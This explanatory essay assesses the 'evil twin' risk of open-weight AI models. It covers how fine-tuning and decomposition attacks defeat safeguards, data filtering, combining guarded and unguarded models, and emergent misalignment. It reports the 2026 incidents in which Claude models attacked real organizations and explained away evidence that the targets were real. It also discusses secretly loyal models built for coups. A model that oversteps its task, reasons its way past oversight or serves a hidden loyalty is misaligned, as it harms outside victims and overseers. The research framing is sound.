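*A Few Steps Further*, the May 2026 study of defenses against malicious fine-tuning, describes the attacker's two aims in terms of two kinds of "loss", the error that training tries to reduce. Harmful loss is low when the model readily answers harmful requests, and capability loss is low when it does well on ordinary tasks. The attacker needs both to be low, so a defender can stop the attack by keeping either one high.

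The study surveyed fifteen defenses. Twelve mainly use what the study calls "anchoring", which tries to keep the model's loss on harmful examples high so that training on them has little effect. The other three use "self-destruction", which lets the harmful training work but makes the model's general ability collapse in the process.

One common way to anchor a model is to look for the small change to it that would do the most damage, and to train the model to behave well despite that change. In simplified form, the developer tries to minimize

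worst loss after any small change to the model + λ × capability loss

where the first loss covers both refusing harmful requests and answering ordinary ones, and λ sets how much extra weight ordinary ability gets. A model that does well on this measure keeps refusing after someone alters it slightly. But the formula covers only small changes, and an attacker can make large ones.

For other defenses, the developer simulates an attack by briefly fine-tuning the model on harmful examples, then uses the result to adjust the original model so that the same attack would achieve less. This method can serve either strategy. An anchoring defense adjusts the model so that it still refuses harmful requests after the simulated attack. CTRAP, a self-destruction defense, adjusts it so that after the attack it answers even ordinary conversation with a meaningless error message. SDD, another self-destruction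 defense, does not use a simulated attack. It trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, in the hope that an attacker who trains away this habit will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

The idea of a model that resists misuse in this way goes back to Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) in *Self-Destructing Models*, first posted in 2022. They argued that developers should expect weights to get out eventually, through open releases or leaks, and should make the weights themselves a last line of defense. They wanted to make a model so hard to adapt to a harmful task, by increasing the examples or computing required, that an attacker "would rather start from scratch", though they didn't expect to make misuse impossible.

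Henderson and colleagues tested this on a small language model. They largely succeeded in stopping it from learning to identify people's gender while keeping it able to identify their professions. Their method simulated the attacker's training, which they found essential because simpler methods barely made the attack harder. Although their paper is titled *Self-Destructing Models*, *A Few Steps Further* classes the method as anchoring, because it aims to keep the model bad at the harmful task, not to wreck it. Later defenses did aim to wreck the model.

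That experiment dealt with one well-defined task, identifying gender, whereas the owner of an evil twin might want help with any crime. The paper's standard for success is also out of date. An attacker who finds one model too expensive to alter doesn't have to build another from scratch, because they can download a different open-weight model that has no such defense. A defense therefore protects the public only to the extent that the developer's model is more capable than the unprotected ones.

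### What happens when the attacker keeps training

*A Few Steps Further* tested six of the fifteen defenses on four open-weight models with 7 billion or 8 billion parameters. The researchers attacked each defended model at three training speeds, for a total of 72 runs, and attacked undefended versions in the same way for comparison. They didn't tailor the attack to any defense. Earlier evaluations had usually stopped after a fixed amount of training, so the researchers trained for longer.

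An AI grader scored the models' answers to 1,000 harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how useful each answer was. In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Some of those rises were trivial, the smallest being 0.022, but the average rise of 0.372 is more worrying. On Llama 3.1, at the fastest training speed, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model finished at 0.528, so by then the defenses were making almost no difference.

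The averages hide a lot of variation, as these four runs at the fastest speed show. Vaccine and VAA are both anchoring defenses.

| Defense | Model | Harmfulness at the end | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Llama 2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP | Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA | Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA | Zephyr | No more than 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

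(Capability is the share of questions the model got right on four standard tests. All figures come from *A Few Steps Further*.)

The attacker did best against Vaccine on Llama 2, ending up with a model both more harmful and more capable than the one the developer would have released. CTRAP, the self-destruction defense, reduced Zephyr's capability by only about an eighth, a loss an attacker would probably accept.

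VAA on Qwen3 worked much better than its place in the count of 72 suggests. The model became more harmful, but its capability fell to about the level of guessing on four-option questions, so an attacker who wanted a competent model would have failed. VAA wasn't designed to have this effect, which is the goal of self-destruction defenses.

The only defense that held was VAA on Zephyr. VAA puts extra emphasis on the examples where the model's safety training is weakest, and harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any of the three speeds. But even before any attack, the defended Zephyr scored only 0.425 for capability, compared with 0.664 for the undefended one. If guessing gets about 0.25, the defense removed more than half of the model's advantage over guessing. Every honest user would be affected by that loss, and most of them would use a different model instead.

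*A Few Steps Further* attributes the general pattern to an asymmetry: the defender has to choose a defense before release and can't change it afterward, while the attacker sees the finished weights before deciding how long to train. Giving the defense more training doesn't solve this, because the attacker can always train for longer still. A safe only has to resist a drill until the police arrive, but nobody will interrupt a person altering a file on their own computer.

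The researchers did each run only once, used one set of harmful examples and didn't test any defense that works mainly by scrambling the model's internal representation of harmful material. One of the nine untested defenses might do better. But the attack was unsophisticated, so the defenses may be weaker against a real attacker than these results suggest. VAA might have failed on Zephyr too if the attack had lasted longer.

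According to the same study, Qi and colleagues found that two well-known defenses could fail after minor changes to the attack. Casper and colleagues write in their review of open-weight safety that designers often report that a defense withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But when other researchers attack the defenses, the best last only several hundred steps of training.

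Safeguards might not protect anyone even if they withstand as many training steps as their designers report. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They think any model's safeguards will fail under enough training on enough data, so a defense can at most make removing them burdensome. It isn't clear whether collecting the data would be much of a burden.

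Most of this research also focuses on defending against fine-tuning, but the easiest way to remove a model's safeguards today is abliteration. Casper and colleagues note that researchers haven't yet tested these defenses against determined attackers who alter models in other ways, including by editing the weights directly. Resisting a month of fine-tuning would be little improvement if a one-command tool could still remove the safeguards.

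Anchoring challenges the premise that people can remove safeguards cheaply. To show that anchoring works, outside testers would have to attack the model in every way they know until they had spent more than it would cost to use an unprotected rival. Plotting the model's harmfulness against the attacker's spending would be more informative than a single pass-or-fail result. *A Few Steps Further* cites advice from researchers who study attacks on AI to double the length of an attack and check that it doesn't become more successful, since few real attackers could afford 100 steps but not 1,000.

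With self-destruction, people can still remove a model's refusals, but doing so is meant to damage the model's capabilities, so the retention premise would no longer hold. A test of self-destruction has to measure harmfulness and capability in the same copy of the model at the same time. It should also check whether ordinary training can repair the damage, because if it can, self-destruction only adds a step for the attacker.

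A developer could also hold back part of the model. Casper and colleagues describe splitting a model between the user's machine and the developer's server, so that neither part works alone. This makes the model slower, because the parts have to communicate constantly, and nobody knows how hard it would be to reconstruct the missing part of a large model. A developer could instead encrypt the model and keep control of the inputs, but current methods handle only tens of millions of parameters, while the largest open-weight models have trillions. These arrangements aren't open-weight releases in the usual sense, because users can't run the whole model independently, but they might be useful as a trial before a full release.

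### Never teaching the dangerous knowledge

All these defenses try to block access to dangerous knowledge that a model already has. In August 2025, researchers from the University of Oxford, the non-profit research group EleutherAI and AISI instead tried training a model without that knowledge (*Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025).

The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter first ran a quick search for suspicious terms, then used a classifier, which is software trained to sort documents, to check more closely. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

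The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects but poorly on questions about biological threats. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, roughly the length of 2,000 novels, and the models still showed substantial resistance. The researchers report that this outperformed existing defenses that developers add after a model's main training by more than a factor of ten.

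The likely reason is that removing refusals from an ordinary model only changes how it behaves, while getting the same help from a filtered model requires teaching it a subject. To do that, an attacker has to find a lot of the right material. A lone amateur who can't tell good virology from bad would struggle to assemble it. A state weapons program could, but it also has less need of the model.

Filtering challenges the uplift premise, but not the removal or retention premises. Anyone can strip the refusals from a filtered model, and the copy will keep all of the original's capabilities, but it will contain little information that helps someone build a biological weapon.

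The main weakness of filtering training data is that a model can use information it is given later. Casper and colleagues report that a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. An attacker could connect an unguarded copy to a search engine so that it can find such papers.

This weakness is serious, but it may not cancel the benefit. The model, or its user, still has to find the right document and recognize it. Human experts are better than beginners at searching for answers in their own field, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models, though they knew of no direct test. Looking up a fact is also easier than working out why an experiment failed. A model given one relevant paper might answer factual questions well but still be bad at this kind of troubleshooting, which is the help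 a novice in a laboratory needs most.

The researchers also found that a technique for making a trained model "unlearn" a subject stopped it from using supplied documents, but this protection didn't survive tampering. So far, no safeguard both survives tampering and prevents a model from using information someone gives it.

The result may also not hold for much larger models. A model with 6.9 billion parameters is much smaller than today's best open-weight models, which may need fewer examples to learn a subject. They might pick up the missing knowledge from the few relevant documents a filter misses, or infer it from harmless ones. Casper and colleagues list both as open questions. They also report that one attempt at filtering had little effect on gpt-oss, so success may depend heavily on the details. They are not neutral about filtering, since Casper and O'Brien worked on both papers.

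Filtering training data would do little to prevent most of the possible crimes involving an unguarded copy. Filtering seems to work for a whole area of science, but Casper and colleagues conclude that it doesn't give lasting protection against toxic language, compliance with harmful requests, or even misuse in narrower scientific topics. A model needs no special knowledge to write a threatening message or pose as a bank's security team, so a developer has nothing to leave out of the training data.

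A related proposal is to teach a model false information about dangerous procedures. This could be quite effective against novices, since those in the 2026 laboratory trial often couldn't tell when a model's advice was wrong. A would-be poisoner might waste months on a method that doesn't work. But Casper and colleagues report that false beliefs are hard to implant reliably and at scale, and that changing one belief can disturb others. For example, a model taught falsehoods about a toxin might also give a doctor harmful advice about a related medicine.

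To find out whether filtering reduces uplift, researchers should remove the refusals from filtered and unfiltered models, give both the same documents and search tools, and compare how well they troubleshoot real laboratory problems. If the filtered model did much worse, a laboratory trial with novices could show whether the difference matters in practice. Multiple-choice questions without documents are much cheaper, but they test the filter under the conditions that suit it best.

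### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI provided the first prominent test of filtering hacking material out of training data in October 2026, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. The Indian Express reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks and kept general programming. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the absolute frontier of hacking ability.

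*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of the experiment. Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the model's practice exercises. It removed both and compared the resulting model with a version that had received the full training.

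The comparison used recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. The model got the program's source code and a short hint, and had up to three attempts to take control of it. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the filtered version on 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the older Kimi K3 succeeded on 33.3%.

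The filter therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. An attacker could make up much of the difference by making more attempts. If attempts were independent, six instead of three would raise the filtered model's success rate from 81% to about 96%. The real gain would be smaller, because the tasks the model fails are probably the harder ones.

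IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* gives results for several models on Moonshot's test and two others, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | Moonshot's own test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 74.7% | 20.7% | 81.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% | 15.0% | 57.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Open | Not given | Not given | 85.7% |
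| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 83.0% | 30.4% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 91.0% | 34.5% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 100% | 42.4% | Not given |

These results support Moonshot's claim that its model is behind the best closed ones. But the best American models had scored only 76% on ExploitBench in July. Different people ran the July tests, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that a filtered open-weight model nearly matched July's best closed models about three months later, which gives defenders hardly more time than they had before.

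Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis found it to be the most capable open-weight model on the company's own hacking tests. The model also didn't refuse any of the questions on safety grounds, so the filter is the main protection inside the model.

Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, concludes that filtering slows the growth of hacking ability but doesn't stop it while general programming ability keeps improving. That seems right for the kind of filtering Moonshot AI did. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Moonshot left security material out of the later training, but the model kept whatever hacking knowledge Kimi K3 already had. K3.1 Pro therefore doesn't test the approach in *Deep Ignorance*,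 which filtered from the start so that the model would never learn the dangerous knowledge.

### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Even a filter that Moonshot applied from the start would probably work less well than one for biology. Most users of a general-purpose model never need to know how to make a virus more transmissible, so a developer can leave out a good deal of virology and still sell a model that writes reports, solves equations and explains how the kidneys work. Biologists and doctors are the main people who lose out, and a closed model with customer checks could serve some of them.

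Hacking skills are much harder to separate from the rest of programming. To break into a program, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does when something unexpected happens, and write code to make that happen. A programmer fixing a bug does nearly the same things. Removing all of these skills would ruin the model for the developer's most valuable customers, while removing only the explicit security material would leave most of the hacking ability intact. Casper and colleagues had already said it was unclear whether filtering could work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need such similar knowledge.

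A model can also rediscover missing knowledge more easily in hacking than in biology. If an exploit fails, the program crashes or carries on as before, and the model can try something else a few seconds later. An agent that programs well can learn a lot from a thousand failures in an afternoon. A model that advises on growing a virus has to wait days for a person to report the result, and the report may be wrong.

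Filtering hacking material out of the training data also hurts defenders, because organizations that use open-weight models to inspect their own software need them to find flaws well. Filtering out biology material harms defenders less immediately, since protecting patients doesn't require a language model to produce fixes overnight.

A single developer's restraint also achieves less when rivals don't join in. DeepSeek's freely available V4.1-Flash did better than the filtered K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test. This may change, as according to Colville, a DeepSeek researcher told a conference in November that the company was exploring whether to restrict some of its models' abilities.

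Moonshot's comparison is still worth copying, because few developers have published results for the same model with and without a filter. But Moonshot tested the filter only on the model as released. A test relevant to the evil twin argument would have outsiders retrain the released weights on public security material and record how much time and money it took to get from 81% back to 90.5%. If this took a few days and a few thousand dollars, the filter would offer little protection against the criminal groups and governments that can afford to run a model of this size.

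## Which risks the threat model leaves out

The evil twin threat model assumes a person who intends harm, a model without its safeguards, and capability no greater than the original model's. Many of the cases that worry researchers lack at least one of these, so AI could still do a great deal of harm even if nobody could remove a model's safeguards and evil twins were impossible.

### Misuse with the safeguards in place

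People can get harmful help from a model that still has its safeguards by asking for things that look harmless, such as an email about an invoice or advice on ordinary laboratory work, or by falsely claiming to be researchers. Better refusal training can't fully solve this, because the harm comes from how the person uses the answer, which the model can't detect.

A state-backed group appears to have misused a model with its safeguards in place on a large scale in 2025. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that September and described it in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to Fortune (2025), the company concluded with high confidence that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into trying to break into about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial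 institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke its attacks into small, innocent-looking tasks and used Claude to carry out attacks as well as to give advice.

This case fits the actor premise poorly. A state-backed group could presumably have afforded to remove the safeguards from a large open-weight model and run it, yet it used Claude, a closed model, with its safeguards on. The most likely reason is that Claude was better at the job than any model the group could download. Using Claude meant giving up some secrecy, because Anthropic could see the activity and investigate it.

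Companies can look for attackers who split a task across conversations by monitoring many conversations together. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that this helps only partly, because these attackers can often still avoid detection.

### Combining a guarded model with a weaker one

An attacker can also divide the work between two models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) observes that many harmful tasks consist of difficult but harmless parts and easy but harmful ones. A strong model with safeguards will do the difficult parts, and a weak model that seldom refuses can do the rest. The strong model never produces anything harmful, and the weak one isn't capable enough to alarm anyone who tests it alone.

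Under the threat model, the attacker succeeds by producing a harmful result, such as a working malicious program, that they could not have produced alone. Without this condition, asking a model to copy out a malicious program the attacker had already written would count as misuse.

Jones and colleagues tested this with 300 tasks that required a working program with a deliberate security flaw. They paired three Claude 3 models with five weaker open-weight models. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest of the three, never succeeded by itself because it refused.

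| Weaker model | Best success rate alone | Success rate with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 31% |

Jones and colleagues highlight the largest jump in the table, from 3% to 43%. Mixtral gained only six points, so a strong partner doesn't always help much. The gains don't come just from splitting up the task, because when they had each model do all the parts by itself, it did much worse than the best pairs.

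The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because GPT-4 graded the programs and Claude wrote the tasks. Paying security experts to check 12,000 answers would have cost too much. The models are also old, and Jones and colleagues expected the problem to grow because success tended to rise when they replaced either model with a stronger one.

How much an attacker gains today from using a guarded model alongside an unguarded one probably depends on the gap in capability between the best models of each kind. In hacking, open-weight models are only months behind, so an attacker may not need a guarded model. The gap could widen if developers filter dangerous knowledge out of their open-weight models. A guarded closed model might then become more useful to an attacker, because it could help with difficult but harmless tasks that the filtered model does badly.

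The evil twin evaluation can miss risks that arise when models are used together. A developer that removes its own model's safeguards and tests the result alone may get a reassuring score, even though the same copy would be dangerous alongside a model that another company runs responsibly. Jones and colleagues want developers to test combinations, and to keep testing after release because any new model could prove dangerous in combination with theirs. Testing every combination would be impractical, but a developer could at least test its unguarded model with the best available model that still has safeguards.

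### When the copy is better than the original

FAR.AI's phrase "within its capabilities" treats the original's ability as a ceiling, but attackers have several ways to raise it.

The threat model leaves out the risk that someone gives the copy new harmful skills. One way is to train it in a dangerous subject, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that a weaker model can also gain harmful skill by training on a guarded model's harmless answers. On chemical weapons tasks, this closed about 40% of the gap between the weaker model and an unrestricted frontier model. If this holds more widely, people could make more dangerous copies of an open-weight model whenever a better closed model comes out, without anyone stealing or jailbreaking the closed model.

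Tools also increase what a model can do, including tools that people develop after its release. A model that is bad at arithmetic can use a calculator, and a model that lacks a fact can look it up.

An attacker can also run many copies at once. This helps a lot with work that divides easily, though it doesn't make any one copy more skilled. If a copy needs an hour to scam one person, it can scam 24 people a day, and a thousand copies can scam 24,000. Extra copies help much less when a single mistake would alert the victim or the police. They also cost money to run, which matters more to a lone criminal than to a government.

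The original model's capability is therefore better understood as the attacker's starting point. This makes FAR.AI's advice stricter and harder to follow, because a developer has to estimate both what the weights can do at release and what someone could build from them.

### Safeguards lost by accident

Most people who fine-tune a model want it to do an ordinary job, such as answering customers' questions about their orders. Qi and colleagues found that this training can also weaken the model's refusals. A shop could end up with a chatbot that answers questions about poisons, and not find out until a customer asks about them.

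The size of this risk depends on the training data. In tests on two open-weight models with 8 billion parameters, Murphy and colleagues found that training on harmless examples alone had only a limited effect, however long they trained. But a very small share of harmful examples was enough to remove nearly all of a model's refusals. A business that trains a model on its customers' old messages might include a few such examples without noticing.

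Accidental loss of safeguards is much easier to deal with than an evil twin, because the owner wants the safeguards back. A business can retest its chatbot after training and filter its answers, which someone who removed the refusals on purpose will not do.

### Copies that don't serve their owner

Narrow training sometimes changes a model much more than the trainer intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

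The effect doesn't always occur. The February post by Murphy and colleagues describes a repeat of the experiment with an open-weight coding model, in which a second dataset from the original research, nicknamed "evil numbers", produced no emergent misalignment. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a threshold meant to exclude gibberish.

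An evil twin is supposed to do whatever its owner wants, but emergent misalignment could make it a bad tool. A copy trained on harmful examples might give dangerous advice even to its owner, or put flaws in the software it writes for them. A careful criminal would be worse off with such a copy, but other people would not necessarily be safer, because it might harm people the owner never meant to target.

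It is unclear how many of the stripped models in circulation have emergent misalignment. There is less reason to expect it from abliteration, which doesn't train the model on harmful examples, although abliteration can have side effects on a model's judgment.

### The 2026 test incidents

In 2026, models broke into real organizations' systems although nobody had asked them to attack a real target. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. It reported three in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September it disclosed a fourth, found in test records that the first search had missed.

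All four incidents happened in standard hacking exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organization's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

Four different models were involved, and they behaved quite differently:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it recognized that the system was real and carried on. It got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
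- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package in a public repository, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realized that the target was real.
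- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its exercise impossible to finish. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, it tried to quit eight times, couldn't, and then attacked an outside organization's machine.

These models were not evil twins, because they still had their safety training, although Anthropic had switched off the filters and monitoring that surround its public models. The training did little to stop them from hacking, probably because they had been told to hack and hacking a simulated target is acceptable.

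In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told that nothing they could reach was real. In September, it revised this view, concluding that the models had also pursued the task recklessly and reasoned in a biased way, dismissing evidence that would have required them to stop.

The evidence for the new view is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the incident and edited what it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same computer output without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognize that the system was real.

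Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. These rates are hard to interpret because the newer models took such an action only after concluding, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

Anthropic acknowledged that the July account had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed, and has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. OpenAI has had this problem too. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, says that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites.

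Better isolation from the internet would have prevented the Anthropic incidents, and Anthropic found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Monitoring was less reliable, since a monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated.

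In the Mythos 5 case, the model wasn't targeting the security company and didn't know it existed before publishing the package. A criminal who sends an evil twin after one company could unintentionally harm many others in the same way, with no filter to stop the agent.

### People who already control the strongest models

Some AI company employees don't need to steal a model or remove its safeguards, because they can use a helpful-only version that their company keeps for testing. An employee who misused one would have a model as compliant as the evil twin and as capable as the company's best model.

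The most detailed argument about this kind of misuse concerns seizures of power. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, civil servants can leak documents, and workers can strike. If AI could do all their jobs, a small group could seize and hold a country without their cooperation.

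Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this might happen. A leader could insist that the AI systems in an army or government obey the leader personally. The head of an AI company could secretly build loyalty to themselves into models that other institutions then adopt. Or a few people could keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to plan strategy, hack into military systems or design weapons.

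Only exclusive access closely resembles the evil twin. A company's chief executive might demand an unrestricted model without monitoring, saying that the safeguards slow their work, and a head of state might demand the same for national security. A secretly loyal model is almost the opposite, because it could refuse harmful requests from nearly everybody and do well in every safety test while helping one person take power.

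Plotters might not need to control most of an army's machines to stage a coup, as Davidson explains in AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that military coups succeed when soldiers come to believe that they will. Most soldiers don't want to fight their colleagues, so they side with whoever seems to be winning. A tenth of the army can therefore win if everyone else thinks the plotters have wide support. Davidson argues that it could be enough for 10% of military AI systems to be loyal to the plotters if the other 90% were built to do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

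### Objections to the coup argument

An obvious objection is that AI isn't capable enough for a coup, and Davidson and colleagues agreed in April 2025 that all three routes needed far more advanced AI than existed then. Models have improved a lot since, but the military scenarios also require armies to have adopted large numbers of machines that can replace soldiers. A coup that relies on better hacking or political strategy would require less change.

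Davidson also accepts that mature democracies have been fairly resistant to military coups, but he considers them less resistant to elected leaders who gradually remove the checks on their own power, as happened in Venezuela. The coup argument seems strongest for these leaders, because they already have lawful authority over much of the state and could introduce obedient AI one department at a time.

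*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that concentrated power doesn't by itself amount to a catastrophe or to people permanently losing control. Anyone who predicts these outcomes has to explain why courts, elections and other means of correction would fail. Davidson and colleagues' explanation is that people correct abuses of power largely by refusing to cooperate. Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that returned power to civilians after discontent spread through society. A government that could replace the discontented with machines would have less reason to give way. But this explanation works well only if automation is nearly complete, because a ruler who still needed half the civil service would have to keep it reasonably content.

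The people most able to seize power could also remove the protections against it. Davidson and colleagues reply that some protections, such as a contract between a company and a government, need more than one party's consent to change. They also think many leaders would take power only if an easy opportunity came up, so even imperfect protections could prevent most attempts.

*Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, lists another objection, which is that concentrating power could reduce other risks from AI. The evil twin is one such risk. If only three organizations in the world held a model that could help make a bioweapon, only those three would need to protect it. The evil twin argument therefore favors keeping dangerous models in few hands, even though the coup argument favors spreading them among many.

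This conflict is smaller than it looks. Davidson and colleagues want several independent groups, such as auditors and different branches of government, to have access to the best models. A company can provide monitored access through its own servers while keeping the weights private. Davidson and colleagues also want companies to guard their unrestricted models against senior executives as well as outsiders, which would also help prevent theft. The two arguments still conflict over open weights, because publishing a model's weights is the surest way to prevent exclusive access to it but also makes the evil twin available to everyone.

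The coup argument shows that keeping a model's weights secret protects the public only from outsiders, and that someone has to watch the insiders as well. It doesn't show that a seizure of power is likely.

### Harms without a culprit

Some harms come from the lawful use of models whose safeguards are intact. When a company replaces its translators with AI, for example, the model is doing what its developer intended. Refusals and filters can't prevent the resulting job losses, so governments would have to respond with other tools, such as retraining and unemployment benefits.

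Dependence could develop in the same way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests that people may come to need AI to take part in society, much as they now need a smartphone, while a handful of companies control access to it. Its prediction that this concentration of power will be nearly impossible to reverse is much harder to support. Competitors and regulators have weakened dominant companies before, and the spread of open-weight models makes it harder for a few companies to control access.

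These slower harms could also make deliberate ones easier. Davidson and colleagues expect job losses to cause unrest, which has raised the risk of coups in the past. They add that a government funded by taxes on AI companies might care less about its citizens' prosperity, as has happened in some countries that depend on oil revenue. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a more comfortable scenario, in which people go along with a small group of oligarchs because they are getting richer, while the oligarchs decide foreign policy and shape what everyone else believes.

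### A fault or a choice?

FAR.AI presented the evil twin as a partial account of AI risk. Murphy and colleagues said in their February post that they were focusing on misuse, but that the same weaknesses could also contribute to misalignment. For example, they said a model that isn't robust could behave harmfully by accident, and a rogue AI agent could exploit weaknesses in other AI systems.

The threat model deliberately leaves out accidents, coups and unemployment. This is sensible because a developer would not know what to test if the threat model covered those risks too.

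Combined models and added skills are different, because they are forms of misuse. The evil twin is meant to estimate how much harm a malicious person could do with a model once it is released, and an evaluation that ignores these forms of misuse can underestimate that harm. The remedy, fairly simple in principle, is to give the stripped model good tools, extra training and a strong guarded model to consult.

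The table compares these cases with the three parts of an evil twin.

| Case | Does someone intend harm? | Are the safeguards gone? | Is capability no greater than the original's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil twin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful use of innocent-looking requests | Yes | No | Yes |
| Strong guarded model combined with a weak one | Yes | Not in the strong model | No, the pair can do more than either |
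| Copy with added skills, tools or many agents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safeguards lost in ordinary fine-tuning | No | Partly or wholly | Yes |
| Emergent misalignment | Not necessarily | Partly or wholly | Usually |
| Anthropic's 2026 test incidents | No | Partly: filters and monitoring were off | Yes |
| Insider with a helpful-only model | Yes | Yes, but nobody had to remove them | Yes |
| Secretly loyal model | Yes | Only for the person it serves | Yes |
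| Job loss and dependence | No | No | Yes |
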